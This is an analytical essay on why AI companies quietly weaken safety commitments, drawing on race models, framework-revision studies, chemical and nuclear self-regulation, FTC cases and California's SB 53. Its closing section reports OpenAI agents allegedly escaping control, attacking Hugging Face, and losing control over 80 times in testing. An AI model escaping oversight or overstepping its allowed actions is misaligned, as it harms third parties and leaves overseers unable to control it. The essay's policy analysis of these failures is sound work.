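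Suppose there are n teams, none of which knows any team's ability, including its own. They all choose the same safety level s, so each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more than losing, so this raises the team's expected payoff by εse/μ. But the cut also adds a risk of disaster in races the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if μ/(en) exceeds 1.

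With μ at 2 and enmity at 1, two teams choose full safety and there is no disaster. Five teams with the same abilities and preferences choose a safety level of 0.4, and disaster follows 60% of the time. Halving the enmity lowers the five-team risk to 20%. This makes it hard to infer a company's values from its choices. A company that cuts safety in a crowded race may care about disaster just as much as one that takes every precaution when it has a single friendly rival.

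Knowledge of abilities makes the race more dangerous in this model. With μ still at 2 and enmity at 1, the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derived give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own ability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak takes more risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts corners to stay ahead. This may favor secrecy in this model, where teams choose their safety level once and can't react to each other. Real companies compete over one AI system after another and can respond to what a rival did last time, so information about each other's conduct matters more.

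### Two companies that can answer each other

Two hypothetical companies have each promised to finish their safety tests before releasing a model. If both keep the promise in a given period, each gets 3. If both drop it, each gets 1. If only one drops it, that company gets 4 and the other gets 0. In a single period, each company does better by dropping the promise whatever its rival does, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival keeps the promise and 1 instead of 0 if the rival drops it. Both companies therefore drop it and get 1 each, though both would prefer the 3 they would get if both kept it.

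Now suppose they play indefinitely, and each keeps its promise until it discovers that the other has broken one, then drops its own for good. Let d be the weight a company gives to the next period compared with this one, so that at d = 0.9 a payoff next period is worth 90% of the same payoff today. Let k be the detection lag in periods. Keeping the promise is worth 3 in every period, or 3/(1 − d) in total. Breaking it secretly is worth 4 for k periods and 1 in each period after that, or (4 − 3dᵏ)/(1 − d) in total. Keeping the promise is therefore worth at least as much as breaking it when dᵏ ≥ 1/3.

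For a company to gain by keeping its promise, d, the weight it gives the next period's payoff relative to this one's, must be at least 0.33 if the rival notices a breach after one period, and at least 0.69 if noticing takes three. A company with d at 0.6 gets 7.5 by keeping its promise. It gets 5.5 by breaking it if the rival notices after one period, and 8.4 if noticing takes three. The only difference is how long the breach stays hidden, so quietness alone weakens cooperation.

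How much a delay in detection weakens cooperation depends on how impatient companies are. If a period is a quarter of a year and a company discounts future money at 10% a year, a breach would have to stay hidden for more than eleven years to be profitable, so ordinary impatience is not enough to make a company break its promise. But d also includes the chance that the next period won't matter, perhaps because one company will have won by then. A company that sees a one-in-four chance each quarter that the race will be decided has a d of 0.75 at most. It would keep its promise if others would notice a breach within three quarters, but not if they would take four. SoundCloud's clause on AI training went unnoticed for about five. The belief that the race will be short, which people at AI companies often express, therefore weakens cooperation more than ordinary impatience does.

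*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a similar result in a more detailed model. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the leader gets ahead of that research, both firms face a risk of disaster that would end their profits. Each sees the other's progress only when a model is deployed, so it learns of a change in pace after a lag. If the risk is low enough, the firms race however short the lag is, and if it is high enough, they can keep to a safe pace however long the lag is. At risk levels in between, they can keep to a safe pace only if the lag is short enough, because a firm that secretly speeds up gains a lead before its rival can respond. If safety research moves at half the firms' top speed and the lag is six months, that lead equals three months of full-speed work.

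Restraint can go unnoticed too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each stop racing for good, but each learns that the other has stopped only after a random delay. If they learn this too slowly, neither firm gains by stopping alone, so racing forever becomes an equilibrium, and disaster is then certain. A company that wants its pause to influence others should therefore announce it, as Anthropic did in November 2026. But when each firm is unsure whether its rival would ever stop, quick detection can tempt both to wait for the other to stop first.

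The two-company game also assumes that both companies prefer that everyone keeps the promise. In the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), that preference depends on the risk of disaster. In each round, two careless players earn 2 each and two careful players earn 1 each. Over the whole race, two careful players expect 59 each, while two careless players expect 68 each, multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster. Careful play is therefore better for both only if the risk exceeds about 13%. Companies that estimate the risk to be below their own equivalent of this threshold have nothing to gain from each other's promises, so the threat of ending cooperation wouldn't stop them from breaking their own.

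Punishment is also a weak point in voluntary commitments. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) simulates developers who copy whichever strategies do best. Some commit and keep their word, some openly refuse to commit, and some commit and then cheat. Commitments worked well when punishing a cheat slowed the punisher only a little, but cheats began to appear when it slowed both equally. In the model's terms, a company that openly withdraws a promise becomes an open refuser, while one that quietly weakens it still appears to be keeping its word.

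AI companies have few easy ways to punish each other. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, report that some companies have begun to measure their models' risk against that of rivals' models, which makes their safeguards depend on what others do, much as in the game. But a company that lowers its own safeguards in response to a rival's lapse mostly harms the public and may have little effect on the rival.

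### From two retreats to a motive

These models explain why a company might retreat, and why it might prefer to do so quietly. Inferring what kind of company made a quiet retreat takes some arithmetic. Suppose half of AI companies put speed first when it conflicts with a rule, and the other half put the rule first. In each conflict, a speed-first company has a 40% chance of quietly weakening the rule, and a rule-first company has a 20% chance. These numbers are invented, and for now only the two-to-one ratio between the chances matters.

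Suppose there are 1,000 speed-first companies and 1,000 rule-first companies. After one conflict, 400 speed-first and 200 rule-first companies have quietly retreated, so the probability that a company that retreated is speed-first is two thirds. After a second conflict, 160 speed-first and 40 rule-first companies have retreated both times, so the probability for a company that retreated twice is 80%.

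Now suppose that one of those 200 companies refuses a demand despite real harm to itself, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon, and that rule-first companies do this, say, 40% of the time and speed-first companies 10%. That leaves 16 companies of each kind, so the odds are even again. One such refusal offsets two quiet retreats because speed-first companies rarely make one. Anthropic's refusal was about military use, so it should probably count for less as evidence of how the company would treat a safety test that delayed a launch.

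#### Two retreats out of how many?

The 80% figure assumes that there were two conflicts and the company retreated in both. But watchdogs search a company's record for retreats and publish the ones they find. Suppose there were ten conflicts. A speed-first company would quietly retreat in at least two of them 95% of the time, and a rule-first company would do so 62% of the time. Learning that a watchdog found at least two retreats therefore raises the probability that the company puts speed first only from 50% to 60%. If the watchdog had checked all ten conflicts and found exactly two retreats, that probability would fall to 29%, because a rule-first company retreats in two out of ten on average. How strongly two retreats suggest that a company puts speed first therefore depends on what it did in its other conflicts.

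The public rarely knows how often companies keep their promises, because kept promises seldom make news and some broken ones never come to light. A company that archives its old policies is also easier to catch changing them than one that deletes them. These biases run in different directions, and nobody has measured their combined effect.

#### Retreats with a common cause

The arithmetic also treats each retreat as a separate piece of evidence. If one lawyer loosened two clauses in the same afternoon, the second change adds no evidence, and the probability stays at two thirds. Counting retreats across companies has the same problem. Within about six months, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all made safeguards depend on their rivals' conduct. Each later company could point to the earlier ones, so these changes are much weaker evidence of how AI companies behave than three independent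 decisions would be.

#### A count that doesn't start from complaints

*Silent Revision* (Zhu 2026) reduced the selection problem by comparing successive versions of safety frameworks commitment by commitment, across twelve revisions at seven companies, whether or not anyone had complained. A change counts as silent if someone reading the company's own account of the revision wouldn't learn which commitment changed and in which direction. Eight of the revisions came with an account, and 64% of the significant changes in those eight were silent by this standard. The figure drops to 30% if a general mention of the kind of commitment that changed counts as disclosure.

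Companies were quieter about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. Under the strict standard, 70% of weakened commitments went unidentified, compared with 52% of strengthened ones. But we can infer little about a change's direction from silence alone, because about half of the improvements were silent too. Excluding wholly new commitments, 78% of all changes in this comparison were weakenings, compared with 82% of the silent ones.

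The ratio of 70 to 52 is about 1.3. It compares changes rather than companies, so it can't replace the invented ratio of two, but it is a reason to try a smaller one. If speed-first companies were only 1.3 times as likely to make a quiet retreat, two retreats would raise even odds to about 63%. Zhu's figures also need caution because language models did much of the coding and no second person independently checked that work, though the gap between weakened and strengthened commitments appeared in seven of the eight revisions.

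### What each explanation predicts

Comparing only speed-first and rule-first companies leaves out ordinary reasons for rewriting a document, such as cautious lawyers, a poor first draft, something the company learned, or a new legal requirement. Each reason would produce a somewhat different pattern of changes.

| Explanation | Timing | Direction | After somebody notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed came first | Shortly before a launch that the old wording would have delayed | Looser, in the clause that stood in the way | The company keeps the change, or gives up only the secrecy |
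| Legal caution | After a lawsuit or a general review, with no product waiting | Broader permissions and softer promises throughout | It retreats quickly, because it wasn't using the new right |
| Poor drafting | At any time | Tighter about as often as looser | It corrects the text quickly and fully |
| Learning | After test results or an incident | Either way, with a specific reason for each change | It keeps the change and can show its evidence |
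| New law | Near the date when the law passes or takes effect, at several companies | Toward the law's wording, with some promises moving to other documents | It keeps the change while the law stands |

Poor drafting can't be the main reason the frameworks changed. Of the 306 existing commitments that Zhu found to have changed significantly, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document, and drafting mistakes should produce a more even mix of stronger and weaker commitments. Poor drafting may still explain individual cases. Legal caution fits Zoom and SoundCloud well, since both gave up rights they said they had never used. But a company that puts speed first might also give up a right it didn't need yet, so a quick reversal is weaker evidence of innocence than it seems.

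Learning could produce a one-sided pattern if the first frameworks promised too much, which is plausible because companies wrote them before they had much experience with the tests. But a company that has learned something usually has a reason to say what it learned. Stelling and colleagues found that in August 2025 xAI dropped a commitment to have outside experts attack its safeguards and replaced "would" with discretionary wording in several places. According to Zhu, xAI published no account of any of its revisions. Anthropic, by contrast, gave reasons when it ended its promise to pause, which outsiders could at least dispute.

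A new law explains some apparent deletions. Gallagher notes that Anthropic published a separate compliance framework just before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic then moved its security-audit commitments into that framework in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but didn't mention the link in its account of the revision. A reader who compared only the two versions of the policy would have concluded that Anthropic had abandoned the audits. Such relocations are rare, though. Zhu found eight in the revisions that companies gave an account of, and the companies didn't mention six of them in those accounts.

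Why a company kept quiet about a change is a separate question from why it made the change. Zhu considers two possible answers from the study of organisations. One is structural secrecy, an idea from Diane Vaughan's research on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. In a large organisation each specialist sees only part of the whole, so the people who write a list of changes record the ones they intended and miss the rest. If this is the cause, improvements should go unlisted as often as retreats. The other is decoupling, in which an organisation shows outsiders a formal structure that differs from what it does. If the cause is decoupling, unflattering changes should be harder to see.

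The difference between 70% and 52% supports decoupling, and so do some individual cases. Google DeepMind once defined a threshold using the example of doubling the pace of AI research compared with 2020 to 2024. It removed the number and the dates, and announced that it had "sharpened" its thresholds. Zhu still draws no conclusion about intent, because the people who write these announcements may simply be proud of what they added.

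The public evidence doesn't show why Anthropic added its footnote on insiders eight days before launching Claude Opus 4. The timing and direction of the change are consistent with the company putting speed first, while the specific argument it gave is consistent with having reconsidered which thefts were likely. Anthropic kept the change, which is what we would expect under either explanation. An internal document showing that staff had settled on the narrower rule before they scheduled the launch would favour the second explanation, that the company had learned something. Insiders such as Kaplan have spoken about competitive pressure in general, and similar testimony about this clause could settle the question either way.

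## Self-regulation in older industries

AI companies' safety promises are only a few years old, and the largest developers have all made similar ones, so researchers can't easily compare companies that promised with companies that didn't. Researchers can make that comparison in the American chemical industry, where some companies joined a self-regulation programme, others stayed out, and the law required both groups to report the toxic chemicals they released.

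### Chemical companies that promised to pollute less

In 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Americans' opinion of the whole chemical industry sank, and polls showed that most people did not distinguish one company from another. The main trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of codes that every member had to adopt. The codes covered more than 100 management practices, from preventing pollution to talking with neighbours.

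The codes prescribed procedures and left the results to each company. A member had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but decided for itself by how much. As King and Lenox (2000) point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, using less office paper was enough to comply. Members assessed their own progress once a year. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so.

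King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit in each year and branch of the industry, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate. This kept plants from scoring badly just because they were large or made something that is dirty to produce.

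The companies that joined were larger and better known than the rest, and they polluted more than similar companies in the same branch of the industry. In one analysis, members then improved more slowly than non-members. A second analysis in effect compared each company with itself before and after it joined or left, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. Few companies joined or left, so this second analysis had little data. Neither analysis found evidence that membership made companies cleaner.

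The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. But after 1990, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by less than 2 among members. King and Lenox suggest the programme may have shifted outside attention to companies that had not joined.

A company's reasons for joining can distort these comparisons. The programme will look worse than it was if companies joined to get help because they found it hard to cut pollution, and better if they were about to clean up anyway and joined to get the credit. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to remove this distortion by looking at the pressures on a company's other plants.

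Suppose regulators in New Jersey push Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there. The cleanup covers some of the work that Responsible Care requires, so joining costs Dow less. If Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too, although those regulators gave that plant no direct reason to pollute less. If plants that entered the programme this way became cleaner than similar plants outside it, membership would be the likely cause.

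Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found no such benefit among 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001. In several versions of their analysis, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee by 7 to 9%, enough to cancel roughly a year of the industry's average progress. In a larger sample from the same years, the increase was about 15%. The method assumes that a company such as Dow doesn't carry cleaner techniques from one plant to another, and the number of employees is a rough measure of a plant's output. The size of the increase is therefore less certain than the lack of a benefit.

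The uncorrected figures would have suggested the opposite, because members' air pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year in the 1990s, against 2.6% for non-members. A trade association could have published those numbers in good faith. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017, but without a comparison group this doesn't show that the programme caused the fall.

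Responsible Care seems to have done better at preventing accidents. Estimates from nearly 3,000 chemical plants over the same years range from 0.66 to 2.99 fewer accidents a year per 100 plants, depending on the method. One plausible reason is that an accident injures a company's own staff and stops production, so managers want to learn how to avoid one, whereas routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If that is right, voluntary codes work best where companies already have a selfish reason to follow them and mainly need to know how.

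### Audits were not enough

In 2002 the chemical industry responded to the criticism by citing a modernised management system and a security programme with mandatory third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 every member of Responsible Care needed outside certification.

Critics of AI companies' self-assessments usually ask for third-party certification, but its record on pollution is disappointing. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* compared members and non-members of a voluntary program at 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible average effect of certification on emissions. Auditors can confirm that a company has a system for managing pollution without establishing that it pollutes less. An auditor of an AI company's safety framework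 would have the same problem if the framework promised only "appropriate" safeguards.

### Promises made under inspection

In self-policing, a company commits to finding and correcting its own violations of the law. Regulators have reason to welcome this because they can't inspect everything. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 and asked under what conditions a commitment to self-regulate led to better compliance.

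Companies were more likely to follow through on voluntary commitments when regulators were closely watching them and their competitors, and when they had made the commitments without an explicit threat of penalties. Companies with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to follow through, so self-regulation worked worst for the companies that most needed to improve.

A regulator can inspect companies often without using threats to demand promises. A company that promises under threat may mainly want the threat to go away. Companies that volunteer without a threat may also have been more conscientious to begin with, in which case the finding partly reflects which companies make promises. The importance of watching competitors fits the models of AI races, in which a company risks less by keeping its word if it knows that somebody would catch a rival breaking the rules.

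AI companies met only one of these two conditions when they made their White House pledges in 2023. They faced no explicit threat of penalties, but no regulator was responsible for inspecting them or their rivals to see whether they complied.

### The nuclear operators' institute

The usual example of successful self-regulation is the American nuclear power industry. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, the companies that ran the country's nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) on the recommendation of a presidential panel. INPO sends teams that include experienced staff on loan from other operators to inspect every plant, and it gives each plant a numerical grade.

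INPO keeps its reviews private, but chief executives must attend the meetings that discuss them, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Michael Morris, who chaired a large utility, told the journal that he always knew how his nuclear station was doing but was less sure about his coal-fired ones. The chemical association also relied on embarrassing laggards in front of their peers. But chemical companies assessed themselves, while nuclear operators assessed one another and could lose money over a bad grade.

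James Ellis, a former head of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), lists insurance rates among the reasons INPO works. The utilities jointly own an insurer that considers INPO's inspections when it sets premiums (Trout 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*). Devanney, who writes an opinionated blog on nuclear power, adds that a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance. He also says the Price-Anderson Act, a law on nuclear liability, in effect makes the operators insure each other. Each operator therefore has a financial interest in how the worst plant is run.

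The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can close a plant, backs up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). According to King and Lenox, INPO has twice shown the NRC its private assessment of a plant, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. Rees (1994), whose *Hostages of Each Other* is the main history of INPO, calls the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". He considers INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents.

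Unlike the chemical studies, the evidence for that judgment can't compare members with non-members, because every operator belongs to INPO. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that it is hard to measure a programme's effect when a whole industry joins at once. The memory of Three Mile Island and a powerful regulator also gave operators reasons to be careful, so nobody can say how much safer the plants would have become with the regulator alone.

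INPO has also missed problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that corrosive fluid had eaten a football-sized hole in the steel of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the radioactive coolant. Lochbaum (2008), a critic of the industry's safety record, argues that INPO's standards are stricter than the regulator's, so any plant that falls below the legal minimum has already fallen below INPO's. He cites Davis-Besse and long outages at other plants as proof that INPO had not corrected the decline in time. This is a fair way to judge INPO, though the declines it did catch mostly stayed private.

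The regulator failed at Davis-Besse too. Senior NRC officials delayed an inspection partly to protect the plant's finances, Sullivan reports in *US Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules*. More recently, a series of developments has challenged the NRC's independence, according to a February 2026 discussion at Columbia University described in the Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator* (2026). If the NRC weakens, INPO may lose some of its influence too.

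### What the successful programmes had

King has since named three features of effective programmes in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*: outside pressure (such as a threat of regulation), a clear and impartial check on compliance, and a forum where members can negotiate new rules. The history of Responsible Care suggests that compliance checks do little without outside pressure. The table compares AI companies' safety frameworks with the two older programmes.

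| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Nuclear operators | AI safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | At most 160 of about 1,500 companies | Every operator | Twelve companies by the end of 2025 |
| Who judges compliance | Each company judged itself | Inspectors, including other operators' staff | Mostly each company, with some outside review |
| What falling short costs | Gentle pressure from the association | A bad grade, dearer insurance and possibly a visit from the regulator | Mainly bad publicity, though some companies now have legal duties |
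| Who can change the rules | The association | The institute | Each company, for itself |

The last row is the most relevant to quiet changes. All these programmes have to revise their rules, so revision is not in itself a fault in AI companies. But a chemical company that wanted a weaker code had to ask for one in front of the other members, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can each rewrite their own frameworks without asking anybody. A shared rulebook would make quiet changes harder, although the members could still agree to weaken it together.

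### Where AI differs

Self-regulation is easier in AI because the industry has few leading companies. In a small group, one or two members may care enough about the industry's reputation to do more than their share, and everyone can see who is shirking. The US nuclear industry had only 26 utilities and 66 sites around 2011, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*, and the utilities knew that their reputation depended on the worst of them. Trout expects an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island to damage every developer in the same way.

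Nuclear utilities mostly did not compete for each other's customers, partly because of government regulation, so an engineer from one could spend weeks inspecting another's plant without costing it sales. An engineer from Google who inspected OpenAI would see the training methods that OpenAI most wants to hide from Google. Peer inspection in AI would therefore probably need inspectors who don't work for a rival. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, thinks a specialised insurer could do the job if it covered only a few large developers against catastrophes. He doesn't expect one to appear unless lawmakers require it.

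AI products also change much faster. A reactor runs for decades, so inspectors can return to the same machine and see whether the operator fixed what they found. Google upgraded Deep Think in February 2026 and released its next model a week later. Inspectors could keep up more easily by examining how a company decides to launch models than by examining each one. But they would then be checking procedures, which was the weakness of Responsible Care's audits.

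The third difference, and the hardest to get around, is that outsiders must rely on indirect measures, such as test scores, because the main dangers that AI companies' safety frameworks cover are catastrophes that haven't happened. King and Lenox could add up pounds of arsenic because a law made every sizable plant report them, and they warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries.

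The oil industry shows how badly an indirect measure can mislead. BP reported that its injury rates and spills had fallen by about 75% since 1999. Yet an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005, and a blowout at its Macondo well killed 11 people on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in 2010. Investigators of the refinery explosion found that managers had measured and rewarded personal safety, such as avoiding slips and sprains, instead of control over major hazards, according to *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the US commission's report on Deepwater Horizon. An AI company could similarly improve its scores on tests for harmful answers while learning little about whether its models would evade its controls.

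Some writers reject the nuclear comparison because AI lacks the physical constraints and distinct accidents of nuclear technology. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) replies that this objection is aimed at weapons, and rightly says that civilian power stations are the better parallel. But a reactor accident happens at a known place and time, and investigators know whose reactor it was. If a model helped somebody plan an attack, its developer might never find out, and other developers would have no accident to learn from.

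An AI institute that copied INPO would also keep its findings private. Ellis lists confidentiality among the things that make INPO work, and it may be necessary, since companies are unlikely to be frank with reviewers who publish everything. But in nuclear power, the regulator and the insurer could act on findings the public didn't see. In AI, outsiders have caught broken promises mostly by reading what companies published. If companies moved their safety reviews into a private institute before a regulator had the power to act on them, the public would know less and nobody would gain the power to punish a lapse.

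## Laws and outside checks that raise the cost of a change

Regulators can already punish companies for some quiet changes, most easily those involving customers' data. Laws on safety frameworks are newer, and California's, the first in the United States, has small penalties. Anthropic and OpenAI have also begun to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, where they can see decisions that don't appear in public documents.

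### Old promises still cover old data

In February 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, warned that companies needing training data might turn to their own users, the most readily available source, and quietly loosen their privacy policies. The FTC wrote that this "may be unfair or deceptive" if users learn of it only through "a surreptitious, retroactive amendment". A retroactive amendment applies to data that people provided under the earlier terms.

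The warning drew on two earlier cases. Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading products, collected customers' details under a policy that ruled out selling, renting or lending them. According to the FTC, it rented them to marketers anyway and later changed the policy, without telling customers, to allow sharing. The FTC called this its first case over a material change to a privacy policy. In 2023 it made a similar allegation against 1Health, a genetic testing company that had expanded the range of third parties it could share customers' data with.

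The Gateway settlement shows how such a case removes the gain from a quiet change. Under the order (FTC, 2004), Gateway could not give outsiders any personal information it had collected before its new policy of 20 June 2003 unless the customer opted in.

Suppose a chatbot company has 100 million conversations that it promised not to train on, and users add 5 million a month. If it quietly drops the promise and nobody stops it, it can train on all 100 million at once. Under an order like Gateway's, it needs users' consent to train on the old conversations. If users agree for a tenth of them, the company gets 10 million and needs another 18 months of new conversations to reach 100 million. The order removes most of the immediate gain, but the company can still set worse terms for future conversations.

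A clause that lets a company revise its policies is a poor defence for applying a new policy to data it already holds, though companies often cite such clauses when criticised. *Website Privacy Policies* (Gotshall, 2004) advised website owners that the clause gives them no right to do this. Howard Beales, who then ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said, "You can change the rules but not after the game has been played." No comparably firm rule protects the people who relied on Anthropic's promise to pause.

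The 2024 warning is a blog post, though, and neither of the cases it cites involved AI training. No FTC case over the terms at Zoom, Adobe or SoundCloud has become public. Such a case would be hard to win if, as the companies say, they never used the data. In the Gateway case, the FTC (2004) could point to unwanted direct mail as a likely injury.

### What California requires, and when

SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. Most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) sets these deadlines for the large developers:

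| What the company must disclose | When | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Its safety framework | At all times, with a review at least once a year | The public |
| A material modification, with a justification | Within 30 days | The public |
| A report on a new or substantially modified model, including summaries of its risk assessments | Before the release or at the same time | The public |
| A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
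| A critical safety incident | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in the urgent cases |

The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards and the theft of model weights. The law sets no minimum standard for any of them, but it requires the company to follow its own framework and forbids materially false or misleading statements about its compliance.

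The second row deals directly with quiet changes. Its weak point is that the law does not define "material", as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) noted. A company that regards a change as a clarification, as OpenAI did with the cybersecurity rule in its framework, can decide that it does not have to explain the change.

Anthropic's footnote on insiders, published eight days before Claude Opus 4, is a useful test of SB 53, although it predates the law. If the edit was material, the law would have given the company until 22 days after the launch to justify it, although Anthropic did so immediately. The law wouldn't have cleared up questions about the timing either, because it requires a company to give a justification but doesn't require anyone to find it convincing.

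The law would have made more difference to the October 2024 changelog, which left out the wider exception for careless rivals. Leaving out a loosened promise could now count as failing to justify a material modification, and an incomplete list might count as a misleading statement. Google's late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro would also have been a violation. But each company's framework sets out how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report, so a company in Google's position with Deep Think would still apply its own test.

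Only the state's attorney general can sue for breaches of these duties, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. The *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) reports that late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million and added an exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith. Gallagher argues that $1 million does little to deter companies of this size. Anthropic was reportedly nearing $20 billion in annual revenue when Gallagher wrote, or $1 million about every 26 minutes. The statute doesn't say how to count violations, so a court might find several in one launch. Even so, a company that wanted to avoid a three-week delay would worry more about the publicity than the fine.

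The protection for whistleblowers may matter more. Companies can't punish or silence staff who manage safety risks for reporting a violation to the attorney general, and must give them an anonymous way to report inside the company. These employees know things that outsiders can't work out from dates and wording, such as whether a team rewrote a clause because a launch was coming. The public won't learn much from their reports, since the attorney general will publish only anonymous summaries, starting in 2027.

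### Anthropic's two documents

A law that enforces whatever a company writes gives the company a reason to write less. Gallagher sees Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework as an example. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, but chose to comply through this much thinner document instead of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher thinks an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the framework, because the company designed it to be easy to follow. Gallagher adds that if the company with the best reputation for safety treats the law as "an exercise in minimizing its commitments", the rest of the industry will do the same.

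Anthropic described the arrangement differently when it published the compliance framework in December 2025, saying the voluntary policy would set out what it considered best practice, even where that went beyond the law. A reasonable argument for this is that a company that risks a penalty for every sentence will stop making ambitious commitments, but can still make them in a separate voluntary document. OpenAI, which used one framework for both compliance and best practice, was accused of breaking the law within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect.

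The critics still have the stronger argument about the most important promise, the pause. The two-document arrangement left that promise only in the voluntary policy, outside the law, and Anthropic dropped it about two months later. SB 53 therefore did not require Anthropic to justify the change, though the company gave its reasons anyway.

However, SB 53 limits what Anthropic can say about its voluntary policy. It separately forbids false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, and this ban is not limited to statements about the legal framework. Anthropic can change its Responsible Scaling Policy freely, but if it said that it had followed the policy when it had not, the attorney general could plausibly sue.

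### Should lawmakers write the standards?

Dean Ball, the former White House adviser who criticised Fable 5's hidden limits, has argued that SB 53 is stronger because it doesn't prescribe what companies must do. In Gallagher's summary, Ball's argument is that AI changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, so technologists should lead. The history of the frameworks gives Ball some support. Anthropic found that testing every three months made its tests worse, and a statute fixing that interval would have been much slower to correct than a company policy. Ball has since joined OpenAI, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report that Ball advised on.

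The Carnegie report defends the same design on different grounds. Lawmakers may entrench bad rules if they act early, but waiting may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to reduce this dilemma by producing evidence, with companies designing their own safeguards and the state checking their claims. On this view, a public record of weakened promises is part of what the law produces for later lawmakers to use. According to the report, the state's checking is still unfinished because California needs better ways to evaluate models and fuller reports of incidents.

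Gallagher accepts that policymakers probably shouldn't write technical standards, but objects to the companies writing them. American accounting uses a third approach, in which a private nonprofit, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes the rules, a federal agency oversees the board, and auditors check companies against rules the companies did not choose. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a version for AI in which the government sets the outcomes and licensed private bodies compete to develop ways to achieve them. Competing bodies might attract clients by being lenient, so the system's success would depend heavily on how strictly the government licensed them.

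### The lawsuits of November 2026

No penalty under SB 53 had become public by early December 2026. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, brought the most serious case against an AI company so far when he sued OpenAI on 16 November over the attack on Hugging Face. The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, both much older than SB 53.

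SB 53 was a poor fit for the attack. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers this a mistake. To be reportable as a critical safety incident, an event generally has to involve death, injury or a catastrophe, and a catastrophe means more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Hundreds of AI agents could therefore attack another company for two and a half days without triggering the duty to report.

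The complaint relies heavily on OpenAI's own statements. According to the state, OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, then broke its own internal policies and ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. The state also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The Jerusalem Post's *California sues OpenAI over alleged AI safety failures* quotes Bonta's claim that the company "put growth and speed ahead of safety".

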